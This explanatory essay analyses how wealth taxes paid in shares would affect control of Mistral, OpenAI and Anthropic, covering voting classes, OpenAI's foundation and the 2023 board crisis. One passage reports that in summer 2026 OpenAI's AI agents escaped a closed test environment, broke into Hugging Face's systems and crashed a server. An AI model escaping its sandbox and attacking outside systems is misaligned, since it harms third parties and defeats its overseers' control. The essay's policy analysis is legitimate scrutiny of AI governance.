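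The tax came back in the October 2025 budget debate, and this time the Assembly rejected it too. The government argued that France had never taxed business assets (Bloomberg, *French Lawmakers Reject Wealth Tax Proposals for Budget*, 2025). The Assembly voted down a Socialist compromise as well, a 3% tax on assets above €10 million that exempted family-run and innovative businesses (IMI Daily, *France's Parliament Rejects Wealth Tax Proposals as Socialist Support Wavers*). In January 2026 the Socialists tried again with a threshold of €10 billion, but their amendment failed (Bouloux, Mercier and colleagues, *Amendement n° CF112*, 2026).

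The compromises were meant to win votes, but they would also have spared Mistral's founders, the AI founders whom the tax might have affected most. The earlier one would probably have exempted their shares as part of an innovative business, and none of the founders is anywhere near the €10 billion threshold of the later one.

The Assembly rejected the tax again on October 16, 2026, after a debate that was already about the 2027 presidential election, according to Boursorama's *Budget : la taxe Zucman enflamme les débats à l'Assemblée* (2026). The Senate also rejected it again on November 24, as Jacquot (2026) reported in *Budget 2027 : le Sénat écarte à nouveau la taxe Zucman*. In early December the government still opposed the tax, and the Senate was due to vote on the budget on December 9, according to Les News Eco's *Budget 2027 : la taxe Zucman relance la bataille sur les milliardaires*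 (2026). The tax is unlikely to become law before the election.

Even if parliament passed the tax, France's Constitutional Council might limit it. Charles de Courson, who led the questioning at the inquiry, said that the Council had accepted wealth tax rates of around 1.5% only with a cap linked to the taxpayer's income, and only 0.5% without one. Zucman replied that those rulings concerned the old wealth tax, which started at about €1 million, and that the Council would have to make a new decision on a minimum tax for the very rich. If it required a cap, the founders of companies that pay no dividends would benefit most, because they have large stakes and small incomes. They might owe very little and have no reason to give up shares.

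### Can Mistral's founders pay?

Investors valued Mistral at €11.7 billion in autumn 2025. Its three founders owned about 20% of it between them, so they would have owed about €47 million a year under the proposed tax, according to *La taxe Zucman* (2026), a critical study from the French business think tank Institut de l'entreprise. The company had annualised revenue of about €300 million but made no profit and paid no dividends. Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, said on France 2 television that raising funds increases a company's valuation, but that this "doesn't necessarily correspond to liquidity".

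Philippe Aghion, a Nobel laureate in economics, has also used Mistral as an example of the harm the tax could do to innovation. Il Foglio's *Mistral AI is growing in France* (2026) suggests that Mistral might not have doubled its value under the tax, because Mensch would have had to sell shares. That is hard to believe, because a founder who sells shares to another investor takes no money out of the company, and €47 million is less than 2% of the €3 billion that Mistral raised in September 2026. Investors who put in that much would probably have bought the founders' shares too.

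The cash problem is more serious when investors are not buying. The Institut de l'entreprise notes that technology valuations fell by 40% on average in 2022. After such a fall, a founder could owe tax on more than the shares are now worth. Borrowing against the shares would also be risky, because a lender can demand more collateral if the shares lose value.

Zucman told the inquiry that selling a few shares is a normal part of a successful founder's life, but he also proposed letting people pay the minimum tax in shares, just as France already lets heirs pay inheritance tax with works of art. He expected only a few dozen taxpayers to need this option. The bill that the Assembly passed in February 2025 did not include it.

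Payment in shares would also make the valuation matter less. Allègre and Timbeau (2026), in *Pourquoi et comment taxer les plus riches?*, warn that a tax based on market valuations could discourage founders from raising money or listing their companies, since both put a price on their shares. A founder who pays in shares hands over 2% of the stake whether the company is worth €10 billion or €20 billion.

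However, founders who could choose between cash and shares would probably use the choice to their advantage, because they know their companies better than the tax office does. They would pay in shares when they thought the official price was too high and in cash when they thought it was too low, so the state would tend to collect overvalued shares.

### A founder with 10%

For example, a founder who owns 10% of a company worth €11.7 billion and pays no other personal tax would owe €23.4 million a year. That is 2% of the founder's €1.17 billion stake, or 0.2% of the company's value.

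Mistral's valuation has since risen to €21.3 billion, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros* (2026). A founder who owns 10% would now owe €42.6 million, but paying in shares would still take 0.2% of the company.

If the founder pays only in shares and the company issues no new ones, the founder's stake falls to 8.2% after ten years and 6.7% after twenty. If the state keeps all the shares it receives, it holds 1.8% after ten years and 3.3% after twenty. In May 2026, according to the Institut de l'entreprise, Zucman suggested rates of 6% or 8% to stop billionaires from accumulating more wealth. At 8%, the founder's stake would fall to 4.3% after ten years and 1.9% after twenty.

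Fundraising can shrink a founder's stake much faster than a 2% tax paid in shares. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* explains that the company's valuation includes the €3 billion it had just raised. If all of that money bought new shares, those shares make up 14.1% of the company, and a founder who held 10% before the round would hold 8.6% after it. The tax would take seven or eight years to reduce the stake by about as much. Founders accept dilution because the company gets money in return, but it reduces their share of the votes just as the tax would.

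Twenty percent of the shares would not give Mistral's three founders a majority in a company with one vote per share, so their control must rest on special voting rights, agreements with investors or the investors' confidence in them. At 2% a year, they would together give up about 0.4% of the company in the first year, which by itself would not threaten any of these sources of control.

### Who votes the state's shares

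The question matters more for an owner who starts with a majority. The Institut de l'entreprise gives the example of a founder who owns 60% of a company worth €500 million and would owe €6 million a year. After ten payments in shares, the founder would own 49% of the company, the state 11% and the other shareholders 40%. The table compares that founder with the one who started with 10%, assuming one vote per share.

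| Who votes the shares paid as tax | Founder with 10%: votes after ten payments | Founder with 60%: votes after ten payments | Payments until the 60% founder loses the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state or a public fund | 8.2% | 49.0% | 10 |
| Nobody | 8.3% | 55.1% | 21 |
| The founder | 10% | 60% | never |
| Investors or employees who buy them | 8.2% | 49.0% | 10 |

If the state votes its 11%, it can decide any dispute between the founder and a united group of other shareholders. Ministers could use those votes themselves or leave them to a public fund. Zucman suggested a fund run by Bpifrance, France's public investment bank. A fund would have the same share of the votes, but who controls them may depend on who appoints its managers and whether a minister can instruct them.

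If nobody votes the state's shares, they drop out of the total, and the founder's 49% of the shares becomes 55% of the votes that can be cast. This protects the founder's control. The state would own more than a tenth of the company but have no say in it, and the founder's majority would last about twice as long.

Three entrepreneurs who support the tax, Thiberge, Rudelle and Batty, went further and proposed that the founder keep voting the shares and have an option to buy them back. A founder could then pay the tax for decades without losing any control. The Institut de l'entreprise compares this version to a temporary deposit and says it empties the tax of economic substance. That criticism is too harsh if the founder has to buy at the current market price, because the state then keeps any gain. If Mistral issued no other shares in between, stock worth €23.4 million in autumn 2025 would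 have been worth about €36.6 million after the September 2026 round. If the option let the founder buy at the old price, the founder would get the €13.2 million gain and the state would have done little more than give the founder a loan.

If the state sells the shares, who controls the company depends on who buys them. Zucman would offer them first to the company's employees and then to other investors living in France. Many small shareholders would rarely outvote a founder with 49%, but a single investor who bought all 11% might become the founder's main rival. Employees might vote for or against the founder. They know more than most shareholders about what an AI company is doing, and some may worry about it, but their jobs depend on the managers they would be judging.

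The law would also need to specify which shares the state accepts. A founder who owns several classes of shares would offer those with the fewest votes, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin could do with their non-voting stock. A rule requiring payment from each class in proportion would prevent this, but super-voting shares might still lose their extra votes on transfer, in which case the founder would lose more votes than the state gained.

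### The state and foreign buyers as owners

Zucman favors public ownership mainly because the whole country would share in the success of companies like Mistral. If the company did well, a fund that kept its shares could earn far more than the original tax. The Institut de l'entreprise objects that unlisted shares bring in no money for public services until the state sells them, probably at a discount. Both points are right, and a government that needs cash this year would be tempted to sell.

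The study's other objection is "creeping nationalisation". By its calculation, the state would own about 18% of a company after ten years and more than 33% after twenty. Those figures are shares of the taxpayer's stake, so they apply to the whole company only if one taxpayer owns all of it. If three founders together own 20%, the state would get 3.7% after ten years and 6.6% after twenty. Nicolas Dufourcq, the head of Bpifrance, made a similar mistake when he warned that Bpifrance would own 20% of the luxury group LVMH in twenty years. Zucman puts the Arnault family's stake in LVMH at 50%, so the state would get about 17%, and only if the family chose to pay entirely in shares despite receiving large dividends.

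Some people would want the state to own shares in an AI company because the company's decisions affect everyone, and a public fund could vote for directors who take safety testing seriously. But a government already has stronger ways to influence the company, including regulation and public contracts, and it commands an army and a police force. Davidson and his colleagues fear coups by heads of government as well as by company leaders, and giving ministers votes in the company would remove one obstacle to a government-led coup. The danger is small if the state has less than 7% of the votes, but it would grow if the state held the deciding votes, as it could in the company whose founder began with 60%.

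The Institut de l'entreprise also says that the prospect of a state representative on the board would deter private investors. Mistral's latest round is some evidence against this, because Samsung led it jointly with a public investor, the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). Private investors might be less willing to invest alongside a public one if the public stake grew every year without anyone agreeing to it.

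Both sides worry about foreign ownership. The study predicts that founders who need cash would have to sell mainly to American or Chinese funds, because Europe has few investors that buy minority stakes in unlisted companies. Zucman would forbid the state to resell its shares to non-residents, and argues that the tax would therefore keep ownership in France. He points out that Mistral's founders already sell to foreigners, including American funds and the Dutch company ASML.

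The ban would cover only the shares the state receives. A founder could still sell to an American fund and pay in cash, and might prefer to, because a sale restricted to French buyers would probably fetch a lower price. But the tax would contribute much less to foreign ownership than fundraising does. After the September round, Mistral's three founders would together give up about 0.34% of the company in a year, while the new shares issued in that round alone were about forty times as much.

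Zucman doubts that concentrated ownership helps companies. He told the inquiry that spreading shares more widely has had neutral or slightly positive effects, particularly when employees own some of them. One of his examples was Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and, he said, owns none of its shares. The example supports his claim that innovation does not need a majority owner. But it also weakens the case for using the tax to limit power, because someone who runs a company without owning shares in it has none to hand over.

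### Taxing the company instead of the founder

In their 2021 brief for T20 Italy, Saez and Zucman proposed a tax on all listed companies and large private companies headquartered in G20 countries. Each year, the company itself would owe 0.2% of the value of its stock, which it could pay in cash or by issuing new shares to the government.

If a founder owns 10% of a company, the levy happens to collect almost the same amount of stock as a 2% personal tax on the founder's stake, about 0.2% of the company. The founder bears the whole loss under the personal tax but only a tenth of it under the levy, because the levy reduces every shareholder's percentage by the same proportion.

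| Tax paid in shares | Founder's stake after 10 years | Founder's stake after 20 years | State's stake after 10 years | State's stake after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year on a founder with 10% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| 0.2% a year on the company | 9.8% | 9.6% | 2.0% | 3.9% |

The levy does not change the existing shareholders' votes relative to one another, so a founder with twice as many votes as the largest investor would still have twice as many. It changes control only when the new votes are enough to decide a close contest. If two rival groups were nearly equal in size, a public fund might decide between them. A founder with 50.5% of the votes would lose the majority after five payments, while one with 60% would keep it until the 92nd.

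Super-voting shares make the levy even weaker. If Meta paid it in ordinary shares, Mark Zuckerberg would keep his voting majority for nearly 200 years. At SpaceX, new ordinary shares would not affect Elon Musk's right to choose most of the board. The levy would also not dilute the Ford family's fixed 40% of the votes or a special voting share like the one Anthropic's founders hold.

A founder who controls the board could also have the company pay in cash. At its latest valuation, Mistral would owe €42.6 million, about 4% of the €1 billion in revenue it expects for 2026. Mistral has just raised €3 billion, so it could easily afford that, and no one's share of the votes would change.

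The levy reaches owners that a personal tax misses. Samsung and ASML would bear part of the charge on Mistral, and Sweden's Wallenberg foundations would bear part of the charge on Investor AB. A founder could not escape it by moving to Switzerland. If the state kept and voted the shares, it would gain a small say in every large company, including those that no rich individual controls, but mostly at the expense of shareholders who already had little power.

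## OpenAI: control by a nonprofit parent

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, without a founder's stake in it. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's board, and the board decides whether Altman stays as chief executive. A personal wealth tax would therefore have no controlling block of shares to shrink. But when the directors removed Altman in November 2023, they had to take him back within five days, largely because of employees who did own part of the company. A wealth tax might reduce those employees' power if it came from the money they stood to make, but not if it came from their skills.

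### Who owns OpenAI and who appoints its board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. Its leaders later explored ending the nonprofit's control, which prompted critics to form a coalition called Eyes on OpenAI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. After almost a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the nonprofit kept control under a new structure, announced on October 28, 2025.

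According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and its subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

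These stakes are economic rights and do not determine who sits on the board. The Foundation alone holds Class N stock, which carries the right to appoint every director. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation keeps this right for as long as it holds that stock, so it could own a much smaller part of the company and still appoint the whole board.

The Foundation's power to dismiss directors is slightly weaker than its power to appoint them. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates, points out that the power to dismiss is not exclusive, although JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* describes it that way. Even if other shareholders managed to dismiss a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

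Ownership stakes in OpenAI have changed since 2025. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money (OpenAI 2026). If all of that money bought new shares, those shares make up 14.3% of the company, and the stake of every earlier holder who bought none is now about a seventh smaller.

| Holder | Stake in October 2025 | Estimated stake after March 2026 | Directors it appoints |
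|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22% | all |
| Microsoft | 27% | 23% | none |
| Employees and earlier investors | 47% | 40% | none |
| Buyers of the new shares | – | 14% | none |

The estimate puts the Foundation's stake at about $190 billion, close to the $200 billion that Not For Private Gain (2026) reported in September. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times, reports that the Foundation's tax filing valued its equity at the end of 2025 at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion.

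OpenAI has not yet listed its shares. It confidentially filed draft paperwork for an IPO in June 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026), and its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company was seeking up to $20 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but too few investors were interested. Raising $20 billion at the lower valuation would reduce the Foundation's stake by less than half a percentage point.

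### Who appoints the appointers

The Foundation has no shareholders, so its sitting directors choose new directors. By autumn 2026 it had eleven directors, and nine of them, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The other two were Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September.

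If the Foundation's board decides by majority, six directors would have to agree to replace the company's board. At least four of them would also sit on the company's board, so they would be voting to remove their colleagues and perhaps themselves. OpenAI says it chose the overlap to avoid "fragmented governance". Directors who sit on both boards learn things about the company that outsiders would not, but they also have to judge their own decisions.

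The attorneys general tried to protect the Foundation's independence in other ways. They had authority because OpenAI's assets belonged to a charity, and they agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for 20 commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) presented the result as securing "structural reform and action on safety".

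Several commitments protect the Foundation's right to appoint directors. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to create any other stock that can vote for directors, to change its mission, or to sell or merge its main assets. The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to any reduction in its Class N rights. The states also required a second director who serves only the Foundation to be in place within a year, and Christiano's appointment met that requirement about six weeks before the deadline.

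Other commitments require the company's directors, when they decide safety and security matters, to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. Kolter's committee belongs to the Foundation and can order the company to reduce a risk, even by halting a model's release. Its approval right covers other company actions "relating to safety and security", but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines those words. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee could block, for example, a military contract or a training run.

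In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said the company had not resisted. The committee can therefore stop a release, and its members don't need to own shares in the company to do so.

### Altman's missing stake

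Writers have disagreed for years about whether Altman secretly or indirectly owns part of OpenAI. He answered the question in an October 2026 Vanity Fair interview, as Dina (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*. He said he holds no direct equity and has only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, which he used to run. He called not taking equity a mistake because it had made people trust him less, and he wished he had taken the stock. When the interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, he said that would be closer to the truth.

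Influence over OpenAI does not depend on how much of it someone owns. Altman has almost no stake, yet he is chief executive and sits on both boards. Microsoft is the largest outside shareholder but appoints no directors, although it has leverage as a supplier of computing power.

Ownership may still matter despite this comparison. Altman needs the support of people who own shares, and they have supported him partly because he has made those shares valuable. A chief executive without stock can have a great deal of power if thousands of colleagues and investors expect to become richer while he stays.

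Altman also has investments outside OpenAI, which a wealth tax would cover. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement with the states, says he holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. About $1.7 billion of that is in Helion Energy, a fusion company that has discussed selling electricity to OpenAI. At the rates Warren proposed in 2019, Altman would owe $49 million a year on $2 billion, which he could pay without affecting his position at OpenAI.

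The tax might slightly reduce a conflict of interest if he paid it by selling shares in OpenAI's suppliers. But at less than 2.5% a year, he would still own most of those shares a decade later. A rule barring him from owning them, or from taking part in decisions about those companies, would deal with the conflict at once.

### Five days in November 2023

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members: Altman, Brockman, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

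Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the directors to reverse the decision. On Sunday night the board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group.

On Monday, November 20, employees published a letter telling the directors to resign and bring both men back. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Sutskever signed too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

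The old directors controlled the nonprofit, the nonprofit controlled the company, and no investor could outvote them. But this formal control was not enough to make their decision last, because if almost everyone had left, the company would have had few people able to build or run its models.

One explanation is that employees had this power because of their skills. Few people could train a large language model in 2023, and Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it, so the staff could plausibly have rebuilt much of their work there. If so, a wealth tax would not reach this power, because Saez and Zucman's tax base leaves out human capital, the one asset that made the threat credible.

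The other explanation for the signatures is money. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' stakes at a valuation of $86 billion, roughly three times OpenAI's value early that year. The sale was reportedly worth about $1 billion, or $1.3 million for each employee if they had all sold equal amounts. It would probably have collapsed if Altman had stayed away and the researchers had followed him, so even employees who had never worked closely with him had a strong reason to sign.

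The two explanations probably account for different parts of what happened. Money helps to explain why nearly everyone signed, including people whose jobs OpenAI could have filled quickly. It explains less well why the directors gave in, because an outside investor with a far larger stake could have protested just as loudly but could not have threatened to take the company's expertise elsewhere. Microsoft's offer makes the financial motive harder to measure, because it meant employees risked less by leaving.

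Even if money was the main motive, a wealth tax would hardly have weakened it. Warren's tax started at $50 million, about 38 times the average employee's part of the sale, so most signers would have owed nothing. An employee above the threshold would have owed 2% of the excess and still had nearly as much financial reason to want Altman back.

The tax could even strengthen that motive among the richest employees. An employee who owned 0.05% of OpenAI, worth $426 million at the March 2026 valuation, and had no other wealth would owe about $7.5 million a year under Warren's rates. Employees of a private company usually have to wait for an organised share sale to raise that much, and Axios reported in June that OpenAI was working on another one. A yearly tax bill would make them more dependent on those sales, and therefore on the executives who arrange them and keep investors enthusiastic.

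Supporters of a wealth tax could answer that employees might pay in shares, as Zucman proposes for France, which would remove the need for cash. A stock market listing would also help. Employees could sell on any trading day once any initial restrictions ended, and no single transaction would be at risk if the board dismissed a chief executive. But employees would still worry about the share price, and a mass resignation would still be a threat.

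### Is the Foundation really in charge?

None of the 20 commitments protects the Foundation from a repeat of the 2023 letter, in which employees threatened to leave after its directors voted to remove Altman. The critics, however, are mostly concerned with ordinary days, when the directors have to notice a problem before they can act on it.

Not For Private Gain argues that the part-time directors on the safety committee lack the means to oversee the company, and the campaign found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help them. By September 2026 the Foundation had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive of its own. At the trial, when a lawyer asked about safety staff, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part that "ensures safety". In November 2025 Altman signed the nonprofit's tax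 return, OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), as its director, president and chief executive.

The campaign's main example is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents got out of a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI staff had connected suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but decided they did not need to stop it. They resumed the tests on July 7, three days after the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI realised its own models were behind the attack only about a week later, after Hugging Face disclosed it.

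Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the safety committee knew about these problems beforehand. If it knew nothing, its power to halt a release was of little use, because the harm happened during testing, before any release. Employees decided whether to continue, and the directors on the committee could overrule only decisions they knew about.

The critics also doubt that the directors are independent of the company's business. Orson Aguilar, a leader of Eyes on OpenAI, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after its agreement with California, and Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all had personal stakes in Cerebras. Taylor runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards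 in July 2026, run companies that are important customers.

OpenAI responds that the nonprofit has always governed the company and still does. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, says the new structure keeps "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry" and that talks with the attorneys general improved the structure. In a letter to California's attorney general during those talks, the company rejected its critics' claim that it was breaking its legal obligations (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI has since said that the safety committee will oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

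OpenAI can also point out that the committee has delayed models and that the Foundation has given a seat to a critic, Christiano. When he joined, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level. He also joined the safety committee, as Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*.

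The critics' points about staff and information are more convincing than their claim that the Foundation has no power. Two delays and Christiano's appointment would be odd if it had none. But the current directors know that three of the four who dismissed Altman in 2023 lost their seats, and the board has not publicly overruled him on anything important since.

A stock market listing would test the arrangement again. Altman says the nonprofit will still govern OpenAI afterwards and that the mission will come before the share price, even if the price "falls a lot". Critics in Fortune (2026) warn future shareholders about unresolved legal questions and undisclosed conflicts of interest. If the Class N rights survive unchanged, public investors would have no vote on directors. Their position would be much like that of buyers of Snap's non-voting shares, except that a charity would control the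 company.

### What a wealth tax would collect

The Foundation and Microsoft are not people, so neither would owe anything under Warren's tax, California's Proposition 40 or the French minimum tax. Microsoft's richest shareholders would owe tax, as would founders, employees and individual investors with large fortunes.

Suppose an individual owned 1% of OpenAI, worth $8.5 billion in March 2026, and nothing else. Warren's tax would take about $245 million in the first year. If the payment came entirely from shares, the owner would be left with 0.97% of the company. The owner could not elect a director before or after the tax. Even if a government confiscated every share that individuals own in OpenAI, the Foundation would still appoint the whole board.

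The effect would be different if the law treated the Foundation's assets as belonging to whoever controls it, as Saez and Zucman suggest for founders and their foundations. If the tax office decided that Altman controlled the OpenAI Foundation, a 2% tax on $200 billion would cost him $4 billion a year, about twice the value of his known stakes in OpenAI's business partners. He could not pay, so he would have to give up enough influence to persuade the tax office that he no longer controlled the Foundation. But the case for taxing him is weak, because he did not give the Foundation its fortune, cannot spend it on himself and has only one of eleven votes on its board. Saez and Zucman's rule suits a donor who keeps control of a gift much better than it suits a charity's employee.

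Their other suggestion is that charities give 2% of their board seats to representatives of the public instead of making a 2% payment. This would reach the people who appoint OpenAI's directors, but 2% of an eleven-member board is about a fifth of a seat. If the obligation accumulated every year, the public would get its first seat in the fifth year. The attorneys general took less than a year to get a second nonprofit director who does not sit on the company's board.

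A government could also own part of OpenAI without gaining control of it. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the federal government a 5% stake, but has not said where its own shares would come from. If the company issued new shares, the Foundation's stake would fall from about 22% to 21%. If the Foundation supplied them all, its stake would fall to 17% and other shareholders' stakes would not change. In either case, the government could vote for directors only if the Foundation agreed in writing to create stock with that right.

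### Why the limit on foundations does not apply

Section 4943 of the tax code, which pushed other charities to sell their controlling stakes after 1969, does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation. The rule generally limits a private foundation and its insiders to 20% of a company's voting stock. Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it still qualifies as a public charity, and Congress left public charities out of the limit.

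If the Foundation lost that status, the limit would affect it far more than its 22% stake suggests, because it would count as holding 100% of the votes. Treasury regulations normally measure voting stock by its power to elect directors, and the Foundation's Class N stock elects all of them. Congress's 2018 exception would not help, because it requires a company to give its profits to charity, and OpenAI has other shareholders to reward.

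A private foundation must also pay out about 5% of its assets each year. For the OpenAI Foundation that would be roughly $10 billion, whereas in March 2026 it said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. It would probably have to sell shares, as a founder might under a wealth tax. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake would fall from 22% to about 13% in a decade. It could still appoint the whole board for as long as it held Class N stock, and only the limit on voting stock would end that control.

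Congress could extend the limit to public charities like the Foundation. The Foundation would then have to give up at least 65% of the votes, since the law allows a foundation no more than 35% even when outsiders control the company. If those votes went to the other shareholders in proportion to their stakes, Microsoft would have the largest block among them, and investors would choose most of the board. The directors would answer mainly to investors who want a return, and the attorneys general would have to rely on the company's charter to make the directors put safety first.

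## Anthropic: a benefit trust, a founders' voting share and an employee share class

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, combines arrangements that Meta and OpenAI use separately. Its seven founders hold a majority in most shareholder votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, and a separate benefit trust elects most of the board, much as the OpenAI Foundation elects OpenAI's. Employees also vote on a few matters. All of these voting rights come from shares with no claim on profits, so a wealth tax could take most of a founder's fortune without taking any of the votes.

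### Five classes of shares

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. It set the price at $83 a share on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026), and trading on Nasdaq began the next day. When the sale closed on November 20, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Seven companies, most of them suppliers, paid another $26 billion for non-voting shares in a private sale.

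The company had set out its classes of stock in October, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | None |
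| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Classes A and N carry all of the company's economic value. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Classes F and T have one share each.

The founders' share works like the Ford family's Class B stock, which carries a fixed 40% of the votes. But the Fords must keep enough shares to hold on to that percentage, while Anthropic's founders need only one share, which pays nothing. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that issuing more Class A stock does not dilute that share. Anthropic created about 1.4 billion new shares in November, which reduced each founder's percentage of the company by about a tenth but left the founders' 50.1% vote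 unchanged.

### Who elects the seven directors

Shareholders as a whole elect three of the seven directors. Since Class F has a majority of those votes, the founders can choose all three. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects the other four.

Accounts of the filing differ on whether the trust elects three directors or four without anyone else's approval. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, says the trust elects four, but one of those seats needs additional approval. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) finds the same condition in the proposed charter. The trust can therefore fill three seats by itself, the founders can fill three, and the remaining seat decides who has the majority. If that seat needs the founders' approval, neither side can form a board majority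 without the other.

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. One of the five positions was empty in November. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees as Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

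The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, so it influences Anthropic mainly by choosing directors. Sharma describes one exception in the company's safety policy. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" normally decide whether a risk report is adequate and what the company may develop or release. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve the report. The trust can therefore veto a report that relies on this argument, which Anthropic might be tempted to use whenever a rival is ahead.

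The trust has fewer votes on the board when a seat it can fill is empty. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong from early October, loops (2026) counted three directors elected by the trust, three elected by shareholders and one vacancy. The seat had been empty since May, when Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for at least four months, the trust's three directors could not have outvoted Amodei and the two other directors if those three had agreed. The trust could have changed this at any time by filling the seat.

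### How seven founders cast one vote

The founders hold Class F through a company called Founder LLC. Its seven members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei (Anthropic's president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority decides how to vote the share, so any four members can control it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

If no majority agrees, the share's votes follow the split among Class A votes, and the public's preferences start to matter. With seven members and a yes-or-no question, this can happen only if someone abstains. It would become more likely if one founder left, because the other six could divide evenly.

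Class F ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. At least five founders would have to leave, which could take decades. Class A shareholders would then have all the general votes and elect three directors. The trust would keep its seats, because Class T has no expiry date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to largely run Anthropic until Class F ends and the trust to run it afterwards.

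Being rich or joining early does not guarantee membership of Founder LLC. Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, and the company acknowledges that people often call him a co-founder, but he is not a member. A wealth tax would treat his shares the same way as Amodei's, although of the two only Amodei has a say in how the Class F shares are voted.

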